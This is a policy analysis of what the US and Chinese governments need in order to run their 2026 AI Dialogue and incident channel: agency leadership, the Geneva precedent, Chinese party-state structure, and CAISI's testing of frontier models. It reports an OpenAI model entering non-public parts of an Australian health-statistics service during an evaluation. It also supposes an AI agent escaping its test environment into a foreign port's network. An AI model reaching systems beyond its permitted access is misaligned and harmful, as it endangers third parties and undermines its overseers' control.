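# What the United States and China each need at home to coordinate on AI threats

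## What the two governments have agreed and what it asks of them

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on artificial intelligence (the Dialogue) and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents (the incident channel). An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent response. The summit text covers both commitments in a few sentences. To keep them, each government needs officials who can test AI models, find out when something has gone wrong, decide what to tell a rival, and reply to that rival's messages with the authority to speak for their government.

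### How a model built in one country can endanger the other

The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them and sell access to them over the internet, so a flaw in one can do harm far from the laboratory that trained it.

The most obvious danger is that one government will mistake an accidental cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack by the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a model belonging to the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records of individual patients. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese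 ministry's servers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to judge, probably within hours, whether this was an accident or an American operation. Analysts at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that where major powers already distrust each other, AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

They also point to biology, where capable models may lower the technical barriers to harmful misuse enough that a small group or even one person could do what once took an advanced state laboratory. An outbreak would threaten both populations whichever country's model had helped to cause it, so the two governments have a common interest whether or not they are on good terms.

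By late summer, after two months of news about rogue AI agents, the US government planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with President Xi Jinping at the White House, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

### From Lima to Washington, 2024 to 2026

The first concrete commitment came in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A first round of official AI talks in Geneva six months earlier had produced modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September summit, describes the Lima statement as still the only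 concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The statement required little administrative work. Neither government had to test a model, share a document or name a contact, because each was describing a decision that it alone controls.

Official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held none for more than two years, given how fast the technology was advancing and the growing number of incidents.

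The two countries' leaders agreed to restart government talks on AI in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's analysts observed that Washington had issued no parallel statement, and they took this as an early sign that the two sides were not equally ready.

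Confusion on the American side lasted into September. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* reports that two people briefed on the planning told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead AI safety talks in the middle of the month, and that a White House official replied that no AI-related meeting was planned for then. The talks took place on Sunday 20 September, during trade consultations in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, which included Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, which reports that the teams held dialogues on the subject but gives no details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Bessent used that weekend's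 meetings to work on the incident channel.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

### Two texts, side by side

The White House released the American text late on 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The South Korean news agency Yonhap quoted its AI passage word for word in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's version appeared on 26 September, and the English wording below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

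| | American wording (Yonhap) | Chinese wording (Xinhua) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status of the Dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
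| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The two texts match closely in substance. Both call for the governments to exchange views, which commits neither to accept a rule, open a laboratory or change a policy. Both governments said they had "agreed to establish" the incident channel, which means it did not yet exist in September.

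The two governments use different terms for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese side kept saying AI. The mismatch need not matter, since the American administration uses its term for AI in general. But it could matter when officials have to decide what belongs on the channel, because "AI-related incidents" could cover both a panic over a faked video and a model that has broken out of its test environment.

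Neither text contains an answer to that. Berkowitz noted on the day that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give. The leaders also agreed on a separate memorandum about military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI incident with a military side could therefore plausibly go through either channel.

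The two governments also disagree about scope. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position. The reporter said China had long favoured broad multilateral governance of AI, including ethical norms and human control, whereas the new arrangement looked like the narrower American idea of safety talks plus early warning. Guo did not answer directly. In Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), he restates China's view that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and says Beijing is willing to keep communicating with Washington through the government dialogue and other channels.

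### What has happened since September

Both sides left the details for the November talks. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in the next round. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out at least three directions for that round. The first is a common way of classifying and grading AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The second is a set of rules for incident notification, covering which events to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. The third is to place AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

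Bessent gave the American version on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026) opens with his warning that neither country should harbour illusions about their differences. In the most specific American statement of purpose so far, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He said the Dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The report also notes, though, that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

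The two agendas overlap on incidents and, more loosely, on how to judge whether a model is dangerous. The Chinese side also wants a larger role for other countries and consequences for failing to report incidents, neither of which appears in Bessent's remarks as reported.

A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the November round and still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

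Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, ed., 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The readout also reports that Trump listed farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for stronger cooperation. It does not mention a round of the Dialogue or the incident channel.

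By comparison, the trade side of the same diplomacy went from a charter to a first meeting within six months. In May the leaders chartered a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods, and it first met by video on 13 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the board's meeting on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, with an agricultural working group to follow. One consultant told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, which surely explains part of this speed.

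On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November, so it is unclear whether the round took place, who attended if it did, and whether the channel works. The American phrase, "the next exchange", is loose enough that the leaders' own hour-long conversation in Shenzhen could count, and Yonhap had read it in September as pointing to that meeting. Xinhua's version refers to a "round" of an AI dialogue, which suggests delegations and an agenda.

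### Three jobs

Under the September texts and the plans for November, the two governments are to write joint guidelines, share information and run the incident channel. Each of these jobs requires different people at home.

Joint guidelines are definitions, risk thresholds and testing practices that both governments accept, whether or not they are binding. The grading of risks that Yuyuan Tantian describes is an example. The two sides might agree, for example, that a model is dangerous once it can break into a well-defended network without human help. That threshold means the same thing to both only if both can run comparable model evaluations, which test what dangerous things a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A government without competent testers could sign the guideline but could not tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

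Information sharing is the routine exchange, between emergencies, of testing methods, some findings and accounts of past incidents. Bessent's exchange of best practices is one form of it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports, though he expects distrust to get in the way even then. The work takes legal skill and nerve, because someone has to know what a document would reveal about a company's product or a country's cyber capabilities and have the standing to release it anyway. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists several related questions that the governments have yet to settle, including Chinese access to American models, the treatment of open-source models and how the talks relate to export controls on AI chips.

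The incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. Before a government can warn anyone, it has to learn of the incident, and the first people to know will often be engineers at a private company. The government then has to decide, with incomplete facts, whether the event is serious enough to report. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

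The jobs depend on each other. Officials on the channel need thresholds to know when to use it, and the people who draft thresholds need real cases to draw on. Yuyuan Tantian makes the second point, arguing that without notification there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing.

### Five functions and the expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's analysts say a government equipped for all this must connect five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, attention to the consequences for industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political authorization. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent being tested at an American company escapes its test environment and gets into the control network of a Chinese port.

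- *Technical evaluation.* Someone has to reconstruct what the model did, whether it could do it again, and whether other copies are running elsewhere.
- *National-security review.* Officials with access to secret intelligence have to rule out that a hostile party steered the model, and check what an honest explanation would reveal about American cyber tools.
- *Industrial policy.* Telling Beijing may expose a company's trade secrets, and stopping the model may interrupt a product on which many businesses rely.
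- *Diplomatic coordination.* The message has to reach the right Chinese office, in words that an anxious reader will not take for a threat or a trick.
- *Political authorization.* A person with the right to speak for the government has to approve the admission that the intruder was American and the intrusion an accident.

The Chinese side would have to go through much the same steps in reverse, starting with engineers who can judge whether the American account fits what they see in the port's systems. If any step fails on either side, the message may arrive late or be disbelieved.

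Asia Society says both countries have institutions for most of these functions, but the functions are split among separate bodies, and no agency in either country combines them. Its analysts consider the most damaging split to be the "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies with power over frontier models are not the ones that understand them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot license a model or block its release, and its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. The security agencies have far more influence but are not built to judge how a model behaves. In China, technical institutes may be able to assess models but may have no authority to set national-security priorities. The Foreign Ministry represents the country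 in AI talks, but it lacks the technical capacity to assess models and the rank to direct the ministries that manage the industry.

Each of the three jobs can fail for lack of either technical expertise or authority. Testers without authority may negotiate an excellent threshold that no ministry will apply, while senior officials without testers may sign one that nobody can measure. The person who picks up a message on the channel may understand it but be unable to act, or have the power to act but misunderstand it. The analysts write that leaders' endorsement without such machinery produces "a channel rather than a process".

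The analysts acknowledge that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental, and offer fragmented bureaucracy as the reason moments of political will may still come to nothing. Their main evidence from earlier US-China AI diplomacy is the Geneva channel of 2024, which did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. They blame its staffing, but a new president might well have dropped a better-staffed channel too. Trump's reluctance about guardrails also fits their account poorly, because it concerns what the American government wants, which reorganising agencies would not change. These doubts leave a narrower but still useful claim. If both leaders do want the September promises kept, they will need officials who can carry out all five functions, and they had not assembled those officials when they made the promises.

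## Choosing who leads and giving them authority

Most of the officials who could carry out the five functions already work in a dozen or so agencies in each capital. Few of them answer to one another, so somebody has to lead them. For example, the Chinese delegation might propose that the two governments exchange their tests of whether a model can break into computer networks. Testers at the US Commerce Department might welcome this, because they would learn how their counterparts measure the same danger. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and helps to protect government systems, might object that a good hacking test reveals how American hackers work.

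A lead agency needs the authority to call together agencies that disagree and to settle their dispute, or get a quick ruling from someone who can. It must also be able to commit the government, so that an answer it gives the other country still holds a month later, after the losing agency has had time to complain. Because an incident may leave only hours for a decision, the lead agency also needs quick access to the US president or Xi.

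### What went wrong in Geneva

The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
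| Other bodies | Commerce Department | Science ministry, NDRC, CAC, industry ministry, Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

Asia Society's analysts take the leaders' posts from the White House statement and the Chinese readout, and Brookings names the two Americans. The other bodies appear in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese side of the talks by Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan lists the Chinese participants in the same order as Beijing's readout. He is less sure that his American list is complete.

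Analysts disagree about what these delegations lacked. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, say the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted from AI risks into politics and trade. Asia Society's analysts think both governments relied on generalists, who had neither the technical knowledge to judge frontier models nor any power over them.

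The lists don't fit either account very well. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with AI at home, a broader group than the Brookings description suggests. The CAC writes and enforces the binding rules, the industry ministry does much of the technical work behind them, and the NDRC and the science ministry handle planning and funding. On the American side, Chhabra and Center both had technology in their titles, but their offices made policy and did not test models. Commerce had a new testing body, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The lists don't show whether Commerce sent a tester or a trade official, or whether the CAC sent an engineer or somebody from its international office.

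Brookings is more accurate about the leads. The Americans came from technology-policy offices, while the Chinese lead came from the department that manages relations with the United States. Officials who handle the whole relationship every day tend to raise every issue in it, including complaints about chip sales, and that may be why the discussion drifted.

Asia Society is also right about authority. A Foreign Ministry department can bring the NDRC and the CAC to the talks, but it cannot tell either of them what to do. The American leads worked closer to their president, but they could not make a company change or withhold a model. The Geneva talks are weak evidence for the popular remedy of sending more engineers, because nobody has shown how many engineers were there. They are better evidence about leadership, since six Chinese bodies attended under a lead that could not give orders to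 the other five.

### Bessent's authority and its limits

Washington chose its lead for the new talks before it had settled much else. By July 2026, Reuters' sources were naming Bessent as the lead, and Quartz (2026) reported that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided.

Treasury Secretary Bessent was chosen to lead more for his role in China policy than for his work on AI. A senior American official said in September that Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were the main people in charge of China policy, so it made sense for Bessent to lead, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report. Bessent does have some standing on AI. In June he was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at the G7 when the president discussed American-led coordination of AI standards with company chiefs. He also helped calm a dispute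 between the White House and Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and people in the industry regard him as pragmatic.

Bessent is also on the side of the administration that wants some oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have encouraged it behind the scenes. One result is that the Commerce Department manages a voluntary review of new models. His support for oversight makes him a credible person to discuss testing with Beijing, but it also means he starts with opponents at home.

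Bessent's greatest asset is his access to the president. After the Shenzhen summit, he announced on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. By his account, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons because it covers every major military operation.

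The promise is a strange subject for a finance minister because it concerns the Pentagon and the Chinese army, and neither Bessent nor his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, runs a military. Trump and Xi can commit their armed forces to it in a conversation. But defence officials have to check whether anyone has since rewritten an order or a weapons manual, and a Treasury secretary cannot instruct them.

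Bessent's staff is another weak point. Asia Society's analysts note that Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI, and they expect his small team to be stretched by all the agencies that will want to take part. He also has no authority over CAISI, which answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick led the AI discussions at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in early September, a couple of weeks before Bessent led the talks with China.

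The two secretaries have disagreed over how far to restrict sales of AI chips, and Bessent had said so openly. On 20 November he played down the disagreement, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If the two departments settle their disputes by following Trump's instructions, Bessent can lead only as long as he can get the president's attention.

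### Other candidates in Washington

The NSC's job is to bring departments together, which Treasury finds hard. Its staff work for the president and pass disagreements up to cabinet level. But the council has no laboratory, and its senior people usually leave with the president who appointed them, as happened after Geneva. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the council's staff heavily and had Secretary of State Marco Rubio double as national security adviser. A smaller staff can still call meetings, but it will struggle to follow up on a technical subject week after week.

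The State Department has the diplomats, and two of its bureaus could take on the AI talks. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability covers escalation, strategic stability and the challenges of emerging technology, and Asia Society's analysts call it the natural home for the arms-control side of the talks. The newer Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with hostile uses of technologies such as AI and cyber weapons. The heads of both bureaus report to an under secretary, so their messages pass through several officials before reaching the president.

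Their mandate also fits only part of the agenda. The analysts doubt that an arms-control approach will work if the talks are mainly about how companies test and release products, because so much commercial money is at stake. Arms-control negotiators have usually dealt with warheads and missiles, which governments own, whereas frontier models belong to companies that can release a new one every few months.

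The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office under Sean Cairncross, has made the boldest bid for leadership within the US government. It played a large part in drafting the June 2026 executive order on classified testing of frontier models, and Asia Society describes its effort to become the lead agency as "a major power play". Its remit clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, but not a model that helps someone design a pathogen, where the office has no particular competence. Asia Society's analysts also consider its influence limited compared with that of Treasury or the NSA.

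The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios, has broader knowledge of AI and is close to the president. Under Trump it has mostly promoted AI, and it helped produce the 2025 AI Action Plan. Asia Society sees Kratsios as a possible member of a delegation, along with Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind an initiative to secure supplies for American data centres. Neither man appears to have given much attention to governing frontier models.

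Treasury has better access than the other four and more power to ensure that a promise is kept, but it probably has the weakest mandate of the five. This is a reason to keep Bessent as chair and give the daily coordination to someone else.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is another possible leader. In October Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and Wiles, and that its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are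 members.

The Force could help the Dialogue by putting Bessent in regular contact with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, under a chairman with direct access to the president. It could also bring their disagreements into the Dialogue. Curi describes competing camps within the administration, with Bessent and Wiles open to some oversight while Michael and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks worry that it would slow development. She reports that officials expect Clayton to bring cohesion, much as he does among the intelligence agencies.

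He has few formal tools for it. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. It therefore depends on Trump's continued interest. Its 120 days of work run out around the end of January 2027. Kupor has suggested that it may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, and the American lead would then have to consult more offices before answering Beijing.

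In Washington, Clayton therefore leads on AI at home and Bessent leads on AI with China. The October announcement did not settle whose view prevails on questions that involve both, such as whether to show Chinese officials an American testing method. Sending Clayton to Beijing would also be awkward. Asia Society's analysts doubt that the NSA belongs in the opening rounds because it is an intelligence agency, and the same objection applies to Clayton, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies.

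### How the party stands over the ministries

China's ministries belong to the state, but political power lies with the Communist Party. The party has commissions of senior leaders for broad fields such as cyberspace, science and foreign affairs, and the ministries report to them. Each commission has an office that handles its daily work, and sometimes that office is also a government agency under another name. For instance, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The party also has committees inside state bodies.

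Sheehan explains that the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. The leaders above them set the direction and give approval but rarely work on the details. An American negotiator may therefore agree on a rule with the person who would draft it and still not know whether the person who must approve it has heard of the idea. Sheehan finds throughout the system that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while more powerful officials often don't have the experience or inclination to do so.

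His guide matches each body to a subject. He wrote it after the May summit, when it already appeared that Bessent would lead for Washington.

| Chinese body | Political line above it | Subject Sheehan would give it |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Ding Xuexiang formally, He Lifeng through personal ties, Premier Li Qiang over both | AI policy as a whole, and leadership of the delegation |
| CAC | Cai Qi, through the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Mandatory testing and standards for frontier models |
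| Science ministry | Ding Xuexiang, through the Central Science and Technology Commission | The scientific direction of AI and its long-term effects |
| Industry ministry | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | Practical applications and industry standards |
| Foreign Ministry | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | International and multilateral governance |

His choice to lead the delegation, opposite Bessent, is He Lifeng. The two already knew each other from the trade talks, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. He also runs the office of the party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, so he can reach Xi quickly. Before becoming vice-premier he ran the NDRC, which his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs.

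Those ties are one reason Sheehan wants the NDRC to lead the working delegation. The other is that China's leaders chose it to coordinate AI policy among the ministries after ChatGPT's success exposed how far the country had fallen behind. They never made the role public. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. One outward sign of the role is that the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of important AI regulations since mid-2023.

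He only briefly addresses a drawback of choosing the NDRC. It also leads the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy, and Asia Society's analysts note that it works mainly on data centres and industrial policy and does little on the safety of frontier models. It therefore has an obvious reason to resist any understanding that would slow a model's release. American negotiators might accept this in order to deal with an agency that other ministries listen to.

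The CAC has the best claim to lead on testing. It has spent five years writing binding rules for algorithms and AI models, at first mainly to control political content, and its subordinate bodies have recently begun to address cyberattacks and loss of control. It also has a short reporting line to Xi through Cai Qi, his chief of staff, who ranks fifth on the Politburo's Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the party. For that reason, Asia Society's analysts expect the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top quickly.

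Yet Sheehan advises against having the CAC lead the whole delegation. It works mainly on domestic matters, and as far as he knows it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, so talks about model safety could easily get mixed up with censorship. Sheehan suggests that the CAC might head a working group on testing instead.

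In July there was a rumour that China might send Cai himself to the first meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this would make a technical exchange more political, but they saw the value of his authority and urged Washington to send officials of similar rank. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who thought senior officials would help only if both sides also brought technical expertise. China sent He Lifeng instead.

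If the NDRC did not lead, Sheehan expected the job to go to the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, whose head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. He considers it an improvement on the North American department, which led in Geneva, because the arms control department's assigned work at least includes AI. But the coordinator brings together AI work only within the Foreign Ministry and has no authority over the NDRC, the CAC or the army.

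The science ministry has an easier relationship with foreigners. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister and former AI scientist, to the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. That year the party also revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the ministry its office. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry is now meant to resemble the White House science office. It advises the leadership and funds large projects, so Washington could use it to explain to Chinese leaders where American researchers think the technology is heading. But it has only an indirect role in regulating AI at home, so it would be a poor choice for enforcing a common testing rule.

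China has traditionally left most diplomacy to state institutions, but its list of participants for the 2024 Geneva meeting included the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body over the Foreign Ministry. Sheehan would like more party commissions to attend because they hold the real power. But the commission's attendance did not keep the Geneva meeting from drifting, so including the party does not guarantee a decision.

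He adds two large caveats, that outsiders can barely see the rivalries among Chinese agencies and that Washington cannot choose its counterparts. His scheme also has a gap on security, because his summary assigns no subject to the army or to the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, which takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. If the two governments begin with AI-driven hacking, some of the Chinese officials who know most about it may be hard for any delegation leader to summon.

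It is hard to tell how much of Sheehan's delegation exists. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry named only He Lifeng and Bessent in its account of the September talks, so it is unclear whether the NDRC or the CAC took part.

### The trade talks as host

The Commerce Ministry gave the Chinese account of the exchange because the talks took place within the ministry's own process, the eighth round of trade consultations. The ministry promised to stay in close touch on follow-up work through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It has its own policy tools, notably export controls, but Asia Society's analysts say that higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology. The ministry can keep the talks going, but it has limited power to decide the issues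 they cover.

The formal Dialogue that the leaders agreed to later that week may become a separate process, but so far the same two people have led it, on much the same calendar. After New York, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He would have been there anyway for the leaders' summit.

The trade channel's great advantage as a host for AI talks is that it already works. He Lifeng, China's standing lead representative for trade with the United States, held consultations with Bessent and Greer in Paris on 15 and 16 March, according to the official readout translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris*. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that the three spoke by video for more than an hour in July to prepare for Xi's visit.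 The separate AI talks, by contrast, had lapsed after Geneva. These three officials would hear an AI question within months at worst, and they can take it to Trump and Xi.

Trade also gives both governments a reason to keep attending meetings, because both want to know what will happen to their tariffs. Neither would lose much if a stand-alone AI committee stopped meeting.

But AI has to share time with other topics. The plan for New York was a few hours of talks on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic questions, with a flexible agenda. The Commerce Ministry's list for the round covered earlier trade commitments, reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur. Comparing methods for testing models requires days of work by specialists rather than trade negotiators.

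A more serious problem is that either government may start to trade safety for something else. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side in the AI talks should describe how it identifies and reduces a risk, and adopt what it finds useful from the other, without negotiating or asking for a concession in return. They want chip export controls kept out entirely, and they cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls and also wants the AI talks confined to safety. If China could get better chips by agreeing to a testing standard, American officials would wonder whether it meant to apply the standard. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about a safety warning that arrived during a tariff dispute.

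That separation is difficult when the same two men handle both AI and trade. In New York, Bessent and He discussed AI in the same talks as a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In his CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent praised the agreement on human control of military AI, defended the chip restrictions and warned of "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using.

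He insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and there is some evidence for this, since the new chip rules did not stop the summit or, by his account, the agreement. Still, a meeting of presidents is much harder to cancel than a working session on test methods. The next strain may come soon. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where decisions appear to be due on the tariff truce and on cuts in duties on some $30 billion of imports from each side.

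The two governments could keep most of the benefits of having He and Bessent in charge, and avoid some of the drawbacks, by moving the technical work into a group with its own calendar. Brookings recommends regular contact among specialists from the relevant agencies, and the CAC-led working group on testing that Sheehan suggests would be the Chinese side. The American side would have to include CAISI, which requires Lutnick's agreement as well as Bessent's. Bessent and He would also have to tell the group in advance to keep meeting during a tariff fight, since its members would otherwise wait for permission.

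## American bodies that can test frontier models

The specialists in a technical working group would need to bring their own test results. If American officials know only what a company has told them about its model, they can pass that on to Beijing but cannot answer questions that go beyond it.

### What a government needs to judge a model

To judge a model independently, a government needs access before release, while the results can still change what the company does. It also needs a version without the safeguards that companies add, such as filters that block questions about hacking. Testers who see only the public version learn how well those safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

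Testing also takes skilled staff who can invent tasks that were not in the model's training data and notice when a low score comes from a badly set up test. AI companies want to hire the same people. Testers need computing power too, because a model may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and they have to repeat the task to get a reliable score.

Some tests require secure rooms and computers approved for classified information. To judge whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, testers must know the correct answer, which is classified.

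Finally, someone must have the right, or preferably the duty, to act on the test results by delaying the release, requiring a fix, or at least warning the people at risk.

No single American body has everything needed to test frontier models. CAISI has experienced testers and agreements with AI companies. The Energy Department has secure rooms and weapons experts, and the NSA's director decides which models count as dangerously good at hacking. None of the three can stop a company from releasing a model.

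### What CAISI can measure

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By October the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. Asia Society lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI.

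CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the best public view of its work. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means its Beijing developer, Z.ai, published the trained model for anyone to download. CAISI compared it with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three American models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores below are percentages.

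| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
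| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score almost the same on science and mathematics, partly because those tests have become too easy to separate them. On the rewriting test, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview. CAISI wrote that test and keeps it private, so no company can have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than Opus 4.6, an older model. An official who had relied on Z.ai's figures would have overrated it.

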